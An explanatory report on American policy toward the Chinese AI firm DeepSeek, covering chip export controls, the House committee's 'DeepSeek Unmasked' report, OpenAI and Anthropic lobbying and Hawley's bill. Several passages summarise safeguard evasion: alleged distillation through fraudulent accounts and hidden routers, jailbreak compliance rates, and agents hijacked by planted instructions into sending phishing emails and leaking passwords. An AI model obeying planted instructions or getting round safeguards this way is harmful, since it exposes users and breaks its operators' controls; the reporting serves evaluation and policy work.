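# US China hawks on DeepSeek: Congress, think tanks and the restrictions AI companies support

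## What is DeepSeek, and what did American AI companies ask Washington to do about it?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that builds large AI models like those used in chatbots. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems, and members of Congress soon called for tighter limits on the chips China can buy and for bans on Chinese AI models. Two of DeepSeek's American competitors, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), asked the government for some of the same measures. People have since disagreed about how strong the security case for those measures is and how much of it came from companies that stood to gain.

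"China hawk" is a neutral term for someone who treats China's government as a strategic adversary and favours restricting its access to American technology and markets. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), chaired by John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan, investigates China's government and its dealings with the United States. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote one of the first bills introduced after DeepSeek released R1. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a smaller one in the same field. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, CNAS, OpenAI and Anthropic each sent the White House advice on AI policy in March 2025.

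### From hedge fund to R1

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades with machine-learning models. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and started DeepSeek in 2023, backed by the fund's chips and research budget. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, shortly before the US government restricted them. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, owned that many.

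In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. R1, released on 20 January 2025, added a second stage of training called reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers to problems in subjects like mathematics and coding. This taught it to reason at length before replying. A week later DeepSeek's iPhone app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost more than $600 billion, about 17% of its market value, in a single day. The shares had mostly recovered by March.

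DeepSeek's technical paper put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure covers only V3's final training run, and leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments, the extra training that turned V3 into R1, and the cost of running the model for users. DeepSeek's paper was clear about this, as CSIS points out, but many of the people who repeated the figure were not. Much of the early commentary took it to mean that AI no longer needed so many chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

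In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared DeepSeek's model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a somewhat stronger model from earlier in 2024 that he wrote had cost "a few $10M's" to train. By his account, which is a competitor's, DeepSeek's model was several times cheaper to train, not hundreds of times cheaper.

By late 2026 DeepSeek was closer to the American leaders on at least one measure. In April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the company's V4 Pro model. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, although the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. In September DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which it called better than V4 Pro and cheaper to run. A Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026),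 cites Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who found that the new model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench leaderboard against 83.4 for Anthropic's best, a gap of 3%, down from 15% early in the year. Points on one leaderboard do not convert into months, and CAISI's tests included some that no developer could have seen in advance. The 3% figure therefore probably understates the gap a little, but there is little doubt that the gap is narrowing.

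### The app and the weights

People use DeepSeek's models in two ways, and a ban on one would not necessarily affect the other. The DeepSeek app and website send whatever the user types to the company's servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on other machines. It offers V4.1-Flash this way on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under a licence that allows commercial use. With 552 billion parameters, V4.1-Flash is far too big for a laptop, but a company can run it in its own data centre or on rented cloud servers. CAISI also used rented Nvidia chips to test V4 Pro.

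Someone who runs the weights this way sends no data to DeepSeek, so privacy worries apply mainly to the app. Both the app and the weights raise worries about how the model behaves, including what it censors, what dangerous requests it will answer, and whether the code it writes has hidden flaws.

Another complaint concerns DeepSeek's suspected use of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and uses the answers as training data for a "student". AI labs routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. Competitors who distil OpenAI's models without permission break its terms of service, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had done so.

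### The chips and the dates

Export controls are rules that require a licence to send listed goods or technology to listed countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the controls on AI chips. It has had to change the threshold for these controls several times since 2022 because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below it.

| Nvidia chip | What it is | Licence needed for China from |
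|---|---|---|
| A100 | Leading AI chip until 2022 | 26 August 2022 |
| H100 | Successor to the A100 | 26 August 2022 |
| H800 | Modified H100, made for the Chinese market | October 2023 |
| H20 | Later chip for China, better suited to running models than to training them | 9 April 2025 |

The August 2022 date comes from a company statement in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022), the H20 date from Nvidia's quarterly results (2025), and the H800 date from an Nvidia securities filing (2026).

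The H800 is the chip that matters most for DeepSeek's story, because DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. The rules published in October 2022 restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design around those limits, but Nvidia slowed the data links on its existing designs and kept selling. CSIS reports that officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not fix it until October 2023, and in the meantime Chinese firms legally bought enormous numbers of these chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warning Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around the limits again, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

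The Trump administration agreed to grant licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in return for 15% of the proceeds, four months after it began requiring them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). China's government then restricted purchases of the chip. The same happened in 2026 with the more powerful H200, and Nvidia told investors in August that H200 sales under the licences made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. Beijing is currently limiting these sales at least as much as Washington is.

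### Four kinds of restriction

Arguments about "banning DeepSeek" often run together measures that have little in common.

- Limits on chips sold to China. These bind Nvidia and other sellers, and aim to slow Chinese AI labs by leaving them short of computing power. An American who uses DeepSeek notices nothing.
- Limits on Chinese models in government. A device ban keeps a product off government-owned phones and computers, and a procurement ban stops agencies buying it. In March 2025 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, urged 47 governors to keep DeepSeek off state devices, according to Inside Government Contracts' *March 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025). In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, found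 it unclear how the order would treat other companies' models that build on DeepSeek's.
- Limits on Chinese models for everyone. These would reach private companies and individuals, and if they covered open weights they would restrict software that people already have on their own machines.
- Limits on Chinese access to American models and cloud computing. A Chinese lab that cannot buy an H100 may be able to rent one in another country, and a lab with an account on an American chatbot can try to distil it. The Remote Access Security Act, which was before Congress in August 2026, could stop cloud companies serving any firm with a Chinese parent.

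The Biden administration had tried to address part of this last problem with its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners were in Tier I and needed no licences. Most other countries were in Tier II, with caps on computing power. Countries in Tier III, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused licences. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

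### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's requests have centred on chips. In early January 2025, before R1's release, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote an op-ed calling for stronger export controls, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. They argued that Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best, were well behind Nvidia's, and that China might not be able to make enough of them.

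R1 looked like evidence against the policy, and Amodei replied in an essay later that month. He argued that DeepSeek's savings were normal, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling perhaps fourfold a year and V3 was roughly on that trend or a little short of it. He also argued that companies spend such savings on training stronger models, so demand for chips keeps rising. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. The United States and its allies would then lead, at least for a time, unless China could also get millions of chips. In that case both countries would have such systems, and China might turn more of its talent and money to military uses.

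Amodei thought smuggling was a limited threat to this plan because a country can hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $100 billion. Amodei also wanted a ban on the H20 chip, which was still legal to sell at the time. Amodei's essay does not call for any limit on the use of DeepSeek's models. Of the company's staff, Amodei wrote, "I don't see DeepSeek themselves as adversaries". They seemed to Amodei to be curious researchers, but beholden to an authoritarian government.

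A temporary chip shortage in China could matter a great deal if the decisive systems need millions of chips and arrive within two years, but slower progress would give China time to build its own supply. The essay says little about the slower scenario, beyond a footnote that Chinese chips would not compete "any time soon".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, took the same position in testimony to the Select Committee on 25 June 2025 and in written answers to members' follow-up questions that September. By then the administration had agreed to license the H20, and Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, called the chip a "crucial missing link" for Chinese developers. Clark also asked Congress to fund BIS at $303 million so it could enforce the rules, and to make CAISI permanent so it could test both foreign and American models. When Representative Haley Stevens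 asked whether open-source models might need licensing, Clark asked for more government testing and did not take up the licensing idea.

In Anthropic's own tests, reported in the same answers, an updated R1 refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. DeepSeek's safeguards were clearly weaker, though the Claude models also answered about half the questions. Clark wrote that the R1 models did not have abilities that would create "materially new national security risks". That finding supports a request for testing better than it would support a ban. Other requests were plainly commercial. Clark wanted agencies to buy AI faster and give every federal worker an AI assistant, and cited Anthropic's Claude Gov models as proof that this could work.

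In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese labs of distillation, or mining Claude for training data. Amodei's essay had taken no position on the practice. *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (insufferable.dev, 2026), an anonymous blog post, argues that such accusations suit Anthropic because they prepare the ground for legal limits on Chinese models.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI went further in the submission that Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, sent on 13 March for the White House's AI Action Plan. OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", compared it with Huawei, and warned that the CCP could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm.

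OpenAI's submission listed security requirements that "could" apply to data centres in Tier I countries. One was a ban on Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei chips, and on "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". News reports described this as a call to ban Chinese models, but the wording is narrower. OpenAI did not say whether the phrase covers all Chinese models or only some of them. Wiggers's *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models* (2025) noted at the time that it was also unclear whether "models" meant DeepSeek's online service, its open weights or both ("PRC" is the People's Republic of China). The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) read the proposal as a ban across every Tier I country and called it protectionism in "democratic garb".

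Read literally, the proposal is a poor match for the reasons given for it. A rule for data centres in America and allied countries would cover the open weights that American companies run on American servers, where no data goes to DeepSeek, but not the DeepSeek app, which runs on servers in China and raises the privacy problem. Since most businesses would have to run a model of that size in a data centre, the rule could come close to a general ban on commercial use. OpenAI also wanted more countries in Tier I, which would have extended the requirement to them.

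The rest of the submission covers nearly every kind of restriction. It proposes keeping the chip controls and perhaps extending them to more chips and their components. Tier III countries would lose access to "democratic AI systems", OpenAI's term for models like its own. Lehane was open about the commercial aims. The export strategy would apply "a commercial growth lens", and American diplomacy in Tier I should seek to "maximally expand" the market share of these systems. The submission also cites DeepSeek as a reason for the government to protect AI companies' right to train on copyrighted material, which is unrelated to the security of Chinese models.

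Two months later, the administration dropped the diffusion rule, which ended the tiers and left the data-centre proposal without the framework it relied on. OpenAI's complaint about distillation was separate from the rule, and the company gave the Select Committee evidence about distillation.

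## What did "DeepSeek Unmasked" find, and how strong was its evidence?

The House Select Committee on China used OpenAI's evidence in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report that Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released on 16 April 2025. The committee called DeepSeek a "profound threat" and made four findings: the app sends Americans' data to China, the model censors its answers to suit the CCP, DeepSeek very probably built the model by unlawful distillation, and it appears to run on restricted Nvidia chips. The evidence the committee gathered itself consisted of Chinese corporate filings, meetings with American companies and a letter from OpenAI. Most of the rest came from news stories, security firms and consultancies.

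The filings show that Liang controls DeepSeek through a partnership that owns 99% of it. The committee relied on weaker evidence for the company's ties to the state. DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised technology district in Hangzhou and has links to a state-backed laboratory, and one of Liang's teachers did research on drone swarms. These are thin grounds for calling the company state-controlled, as OpenAI had done a month earlier. Chinese law does, however, give the government considerable power over any company in China.

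### Data sent to China

DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms that users' data goes to China, so a federal employee who pastes a draft memo into the app puts it where the Chinese government could obtain it. The committee cited no case in which the authorities had obtained an American's chats, but the risk alone is a fair reason to keep the app off government phones.

The committee also wrote that the data passes through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. US regulators barred China Mobile from the American market in 2019, and the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company. The claim rests on February 2025 stories from the Associated Press and ABC News about the security firm Feroot, which found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's web login page. The links suggest that the page can contact China Mobile's systems, but they don't show how much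 data goes there. The committee conceded that the extent of transmission "remains unconfirmed", yet in the next paragraph it wrote that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks the Chinese government controls.

Some of the smaller claims are also hard to check. The committee wrote that DeepSeek uses tracking tools from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent, but its endnote gives no source for this and covers only how the US government classifies two of those companies. Even if true, the claim applies only to the app and website, not the open weights.

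### Censorship

According to the committee, DeepSeek alters or suppresses its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The figure comes from Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI models. Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* describes the method. Promptfoo picked topics that the CCP was likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution. It wrote some questions and used synthetic data to extend them to 1,360, about 20 for each topic. R1 gave canned refusals to about 85% of them, and most of the others were not specific enough to China to trigger one.

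The 85% is therefore a share of questions that Promptfoo chose because it expected DeepSeek to censor them. The committee's report kept that qualification, but the Republicans' press release dropped it. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) wrongly applies the figure to DeepSeek's responses in general, saying that "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses" suppress such content. The Democrats' version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), leaves the number out.

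The committee also called the censorship "a calculated effort to expand the PRC's control over global information". Webster, by contrast, found the refusals crude and easy to get round, for instance by asking for a novel or by moving the question to another country, and guessed that DeepSeek had done the bare minimum to satisfy the authorities. Ars Technica, in an article reprinted in Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, got detailed answers to some prompts that Promptfoo had seen refused. Fortune (2025) found that a small version running on a laptop would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but that version was another developer's model trained on R1's outputs, so it is a poor guide to R1. DeepSeek clearly censors its models, but the evidence for a worldwide propaganda plan is weak.

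### Distillation

In its summary, the committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful" distillation and was "stealing" from American models. In the body of the report, it made a different accusation, that DeepSeek had violated American companies' terms of service. Those terms are a contract, and a customer who breaks them can lose the account and perhaps face a lawsuit. But OpenAI's own service had supplied the outputs in question, and nobody accused DeepSeek of copying OpenAI's weights.

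The law is unsettled. The law firm Fenwick, cited by CSIS, doubted that a claim for breach of terms would adequately protect the owner of the teacher model. The House Select Committee on China alleged, without giving a source, that DeepSeek's staff had used aliases and hidden their payments, which could amount to fraud. By April 2026 the committee was choosing its words more carefully. In a report on what China can buy and what it must steal, it explained that it was using "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" and that existing law did not clearly cover some of the conduct.

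The two parties also differed in how sure they were. Republicans said in their press release that DeepSeek "was trained" on material unlawfully obtained from American models. Democrats said in theirs that it "was likely trained" on such material, which is closer to the report.

The evidence in 2025 came mainly from OpenAI. The company wrote to the committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used OpenAI models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said it saw its own models' phrasing and ways of reasoning in R1. Unnamed "industry leaders" told the committee they had "high confidence" that distillation had taken place. The committee published no account records that an outsider could check. There was also evidence that did not rely on OpenAI's claims, as early DeepSeek models often said they were ChatGPT when users asked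 what they were. CSIS considered the evidence quite strong, although a model can also pick up that habit from ChatGPT text on the web.

More evidence followed in 2026. On 12 February OpenAI sent the committee a memo about accounts linked to DeepSeek employees, according to a Reuters report in The News. OpenAI said the employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and had written code to collect the outputs automatically. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

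DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of that total, while MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million. Still, a fairly small number of good examples can be useful. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), reports that DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 samples to teach smaller models to reason. Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek's prompts had asked Claude to spell out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is what such training requires, and that it had traced the accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic also used the findings to argue for export controls, saying that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips.

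In April the government made the same accusation in a memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, which accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation (PBS, 2026). The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026), and it is unclear how much of the government's information came from the AI labs. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and none of the three accused labs had replied when TechInformed reported Anthropic's allegations. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributed the campaign to American unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models.

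DeepSeek very probably distilled American models, and the case is stronger now than it was in April 2025. It is much less certain how much distillation contributed to R1. The committee called R1 an "imitation", but CSIS judged DeepSeek's technical advances to be real, since Western researchers had tried its methods and found that they worked. Some of the methods were new, and American companies had already found others without publishing them.

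### Sixty thousand chips

The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used "tens of thousands" of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. The word "currently" matters because the number covers four kinds of chip that became subject to controls at different times. The number comes from SemiAnalysis, which relied on anonymous industry sources.

| Nvidia chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Could a Chinese company have bought it lawfully? |
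|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, until August 2022; High-Flyer invested in its A100s in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until April 2025, after R1's release |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |

All 60,000 chips would have needed a licence by the day the committee published, but the H20s had needed one for only a week. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, must have involved someone breaking the rules, and only if DeepSeek had them in China rather than renting them abroad, which the rules allowed. Smuggling 10,000 H100s would be a serious breach. DeepSeek could also have bought some of the other chips unlawfully, such as H800s after October 2023, but the estimate is not evidence that it did.

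Both parties' press releases went further and said DeepSeek was "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, which also uses them for trading.

Most of the evidence about training points to H800s. DeepSeek reported using them for V3, and CSIS notes that many of its engineering methods make most sense on chips with slow data links. In September 2025 DeepSeek wrote in *Nature* that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s (Jacobs, *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*). But DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any use of H100s, and CSIS mentions Chinese news reports that it used them for R1. The committee later obtained Nvidia records that also refer to H800s, but they give the same number of chip-hours that DeepSeek had published, so Nvidia's staff may have repeated DeepSeek's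 figure.

The committee also pointed to Singapore, because Nvidia bills far more sales there than it ships there. It wrote that Singapore had charged three people with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The headline of the Reuters story it cited was more cautious, giving the charge as fraud and attributing the link to Nvidia chips to the media. Nvidia replied that it follows the government's directions "to the letter" and that goods billed to Singapore go to places such as the United States and Taiwan, "not to China" (Claims Journal, 2025). DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment.

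Stronger evidence of a breach, involving newer chips, came later. In its April 2026 report, the committee cited a story in The Information that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not lawfully buy. A senior Trump administration official, whom Reuters did not name, had confirmed this in February 2026.

Moolenaar had meanwhile become more certain about the 2025 findings in his letters. In a July 2025 letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on China, 2025), he said the report had shown that H20s "directly enabled" DeepSeek's development. The report had only listed H20s among the chips DeepSeek probably had.

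### What official tests found

*DeepSeek Unmasked* contains very little about whether the model itself is safe to use. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), looked into this in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives three results that bear on security:

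- Hijacking. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks such as handling email, can come across malicious instructions while it works. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. In simulations they sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.
- Jailbreaking. With a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
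- Propaganda. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American models did.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the tests cannot confirm or refute the claim about data going to China. They show that some of the risks remain even when the model is hosted in America. The publisher was hardly neutral, since Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But the gaps between DeepSeek and American models are too large to dismiss for that reason.

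The most worrying evidence that R1 might be sabotaged, and not just weakly protected, came from CrowdStrike, a private cybersecurity company. In January 2026 Moolenaar, writing for the House Select Committee on China (2026), cited tests in which CrowdStrike ran R1 on its own computer and asked it for code. When prompts mentioned subjects the CCP considers sensitive, such as Uyghurs or Falun Gong, the code was up to 50% more likely to contain severe security flaws. CrowdStrike could not determine why, and the tests do not establish intent. The increase might be a side effect of training the model to avoid those subjects.

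By 2026 the official evidence was more mixed. CAISI's published results for V4 Pro covered only ability and cost, not hijacking or censorship, so the 2025 figures may not hold for DeepSeek's current models. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, so poor security does not seem to be a fixed feature of Chinese models. CAISI added that people who host any open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

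### What the committee recommended

The committee made more than a dozen recommendations, including more money for BIS, rewards for people who report smuggling, and closer monitoring of China's progress towards highly advanced AI. Four of its recommendations matter most for the later debate.

- A federal procurement ban on all AI models from China, including a ban on their use on government devices.
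- Export controls on more chips that are good at training or running models, such as the H20.
- Remote access controls, to stop Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad.
- Location checks built into chips, as a condition of licences to export them to countries where smuggling is likely.

The procurement ban is much broader than the findings behind it. It covers every Chinese developer, although the committee had investigated only one. It also covers open weights, although the finding about data applied only to the app and website. The committee justified the ban on grounds of national security and China's strategy "to capture AI market share" with cheap open-source models. The second reason is a commercial concern, which none of the four findings covers. NIST's tests would have made a better security argument, but they came five months later. The chip proposals fit the evidence better,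 since renting and smuggling are the obvious ways round a ban on sales.

### From the app to the market

During 2026 the committee shifted its attention away from the app. In his January letter, Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to write sector-by-sector rules for the use of Chinese models in the United States. Such rules could apply to private companies, which the 2025 procurement ban would not.

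The committee's April 2026 report focused on supply, and now stressed how much China could obtain lawfully, including licensed H200s and rented chips in countries like Malaysia. It also described companies reselling access to American models, one of which listed "model distillation training" among the uses of its service. The committee wanted Congress to treat distillation as industrial espionage, and BIS to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for its trade blacklist, the Entity List. It also claimed that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western equipment, chips and stolen model capabilities. That claim is hard to reconcile with CSIS's view of DeepSeek's engineering.

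On 20 November 2026 the committee published a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee, after a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The main focus was now American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. CAISI's results support the finding on price, since V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

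The two chairmen compared the situation to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen worried that companies would come to depend on Chinese models and then face higher prices or lose access. The first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and the next is about finding out where Chinese models are already in use. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's announcement accompanying the report, described companies as choosing between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. This explains why people use Chinese models more candidly than anything in *DeepSeek Unmasked* does, and it makes the problem largely one of competition.

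The chairmen also made a newer security argument about hacking. They wrote that an open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and that anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also cited public reports that an attacker had used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks. These dangers are serious, but restricting American companies' use of Chinese models would do little to reduce them, because attackers could still download the weights. An equally capable American open-weight model would carry much the same risk.

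## Which bills and bans followed, and what do they forbid?

As of early December 2026, no federal measure stops private companies or individuals in the United States from using DeepSeek's app or its open weights. The bans in force apply to governments and the firms that work for them, and the chip rules apply to sellers and cloud companies. A bill that Hawley introduced on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, would forbid much more.

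| Measure | Whom it binds | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill (S. 321) | All Americans, US companies and universities | AI imports from China and exports to it, joint research, some investment | Proposed January 2025; in committee that April |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (S. 765) | Federal executive agencies | The DeepSeek app and its successors | Proposed 2025 |
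| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | AI models from all foreign adversaries | Not passed as of 19 October 2026 |
| Orders in Texas, New York and Virginia | State employees; in Virginia also contractors and users of state wifi | DeepSeek on state devices or networks | Issued early 2025 |
| Law of December 2025 | Intelligence agencies | DeepSeek in national security systems | Passed |
| Homeland Security order #2026-01 | Federal civilian agencies and their contractors | DeepSeek's products, and other products "developed using" them | Dated July 2026, published October |
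| H20 licence requirement | Nvidia | Sales of the chip to China | Since April 2025; licences available since that August |
| Gottheimer–Moolenaar cloud bill | US cloud companies | Identity checks on customers | Proposed June 2026 |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Companies that rent out advanced AI chips | Use of those chips by Chinese AI firms | Issued 16 November 2026 |

### Hawley's bill

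S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it, starting 180 days after the bill became law. It would also forbid Americans to do AI research in China, to do it with or for Chinese companies, universities, laboratories or government bodies, or to pass information about AI research to or from such organizations.

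The third ban, on owning or lending to Chinese AI companies, would start after a year. It would apply to Chinese entities that research AI or produce AI technology, but only if they also help China's military or surveillance programmes or take part in human rights abuses. Many summaries suggest a broader ban. *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*, a briefing by the law firm Mintz, leaves out the military, surveillance and human rights conditions.

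A company that broke the research ban would face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Both would forfeit their federal contracts, grants and licences. The bill also adds the research offence to immigration law's list of "aggravated felonies", for which the government can deport non-citizens. Violations of the trade ban would carry the penalties of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

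In his office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), Hawley argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States", and that American economic superiority meant "cutting China off from American ingenuity". These arguments support limits on exports, research and investment much better than they support the import ban, because running DeepSeek's free model weights sends the company neither money nor data.

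The bill had no cosponsors and no House companion when Hawley introduced it, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and was still there in April 2025, according to Mintz. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, did join Hawley on chips. On 3 February 2025 they asked Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, to "update and enforce our export controls".

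### Would downloading DeepSeek's weights be a crime?

The bill might forbid downloading DeepSeek's models, depending on how a court interpreted its ban on "importation". The bill's definition of technology includes software developed to run AI, which very probably covers a model's weights, and DeepSeek develops its models in China. But the bill does not define "importation", so it is unclear whether the ban covers downloads or only goods that cross a border.

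If a download counts as an import, only people who broke the ban wilfully would face criminal penalties. Others could face civil penalties. Where the file is stored might also matter. If Hugging Face, an American company, kept a copy of the weights on a server in the United States, nothing would cross the border when an American downloaded them, and the importer would arguably be whoever uploaded the file. The bill does not forbid owning or running a model, so people who already had R1 when the ban began could apparently keep using it. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write regulations, which could settle some of these points.

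The app raises the same question, since installing it puts Chinese software on an American phone.

The research ban could apply to people who never download a model. It covers intentional transfers of "information relating to research" directly from a Chinese company, with no exception for published work and no grace period. Read literally, it could include an American engineer who downloads a technical paper from DeepSeek's website. The penalty would be a fine and the loss of federal contracts and benefits, not prison.

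### Objections to the bill

Gupta and Reddie (2025), both at the University of California, Berkeley, made the fullest early case against the bill in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, published in the law and security journal Lawfare. They wrote that the bill's definition of AI covers practically all software. The definition ends with a catch-all that arguably includes spreadsheets, since it covers any automated system that uses computation to do things like determine outcomes, collect data or "otherwise interact with humans".

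Their main worry was open-source code, which anyone can use and help write. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, contains code from engineers at Chinese companies. So do NumPy, which handles the underlying mathematics, and vLLM, which runs language models efficiently. American AI companies depend on tools like these, and under the import ban they would have to work out which parts came from China. The government has required lists of software components since 2021, but Gupta and Reddie say that government and industry still struggle to trace where code comes from.

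The export ban has a similar problem, because a researcher who posts code publicly would be exporting it as soon as a Chinese laboratory downloaded it. American policy has long exempted basic research meant for publication from export rules, but the bill contains no such exemption. Congress could fix this with a sentence or two, but the objection to the current text is hard to answer.

Some of their points about research ties are weaker. They note that 19% of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese papers have an American one, and conclude that Americans more often seek out Chinese partners. But both percentages count the same joint papers, so the gap only means that there are about twice as many Chinese papers as American ones. They also say the investment ban endangers laboratories like Microsoft Research Asia, which produced an influential image-recognition model.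 The research ban is the greater threat to such a laboratory, since it covers all AI research that Americans do in China.

Gupta and Reddie also doubted that the government could enforce the bill, because the Justice and Commerce teams in places like Silicon Valley were already "threadbare". They expected Congress to reject the bill unless it was heavily revised.

### Bills about the government's own use

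On the day Hawley introduced his bill, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi made a smaller request, asking Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, to consider changing federal purchasing rules so that agencies could not buy AI systems "based on PRC models such as DeepSeek", Inside Global Tech reported. Two bills would put similar limits into law.

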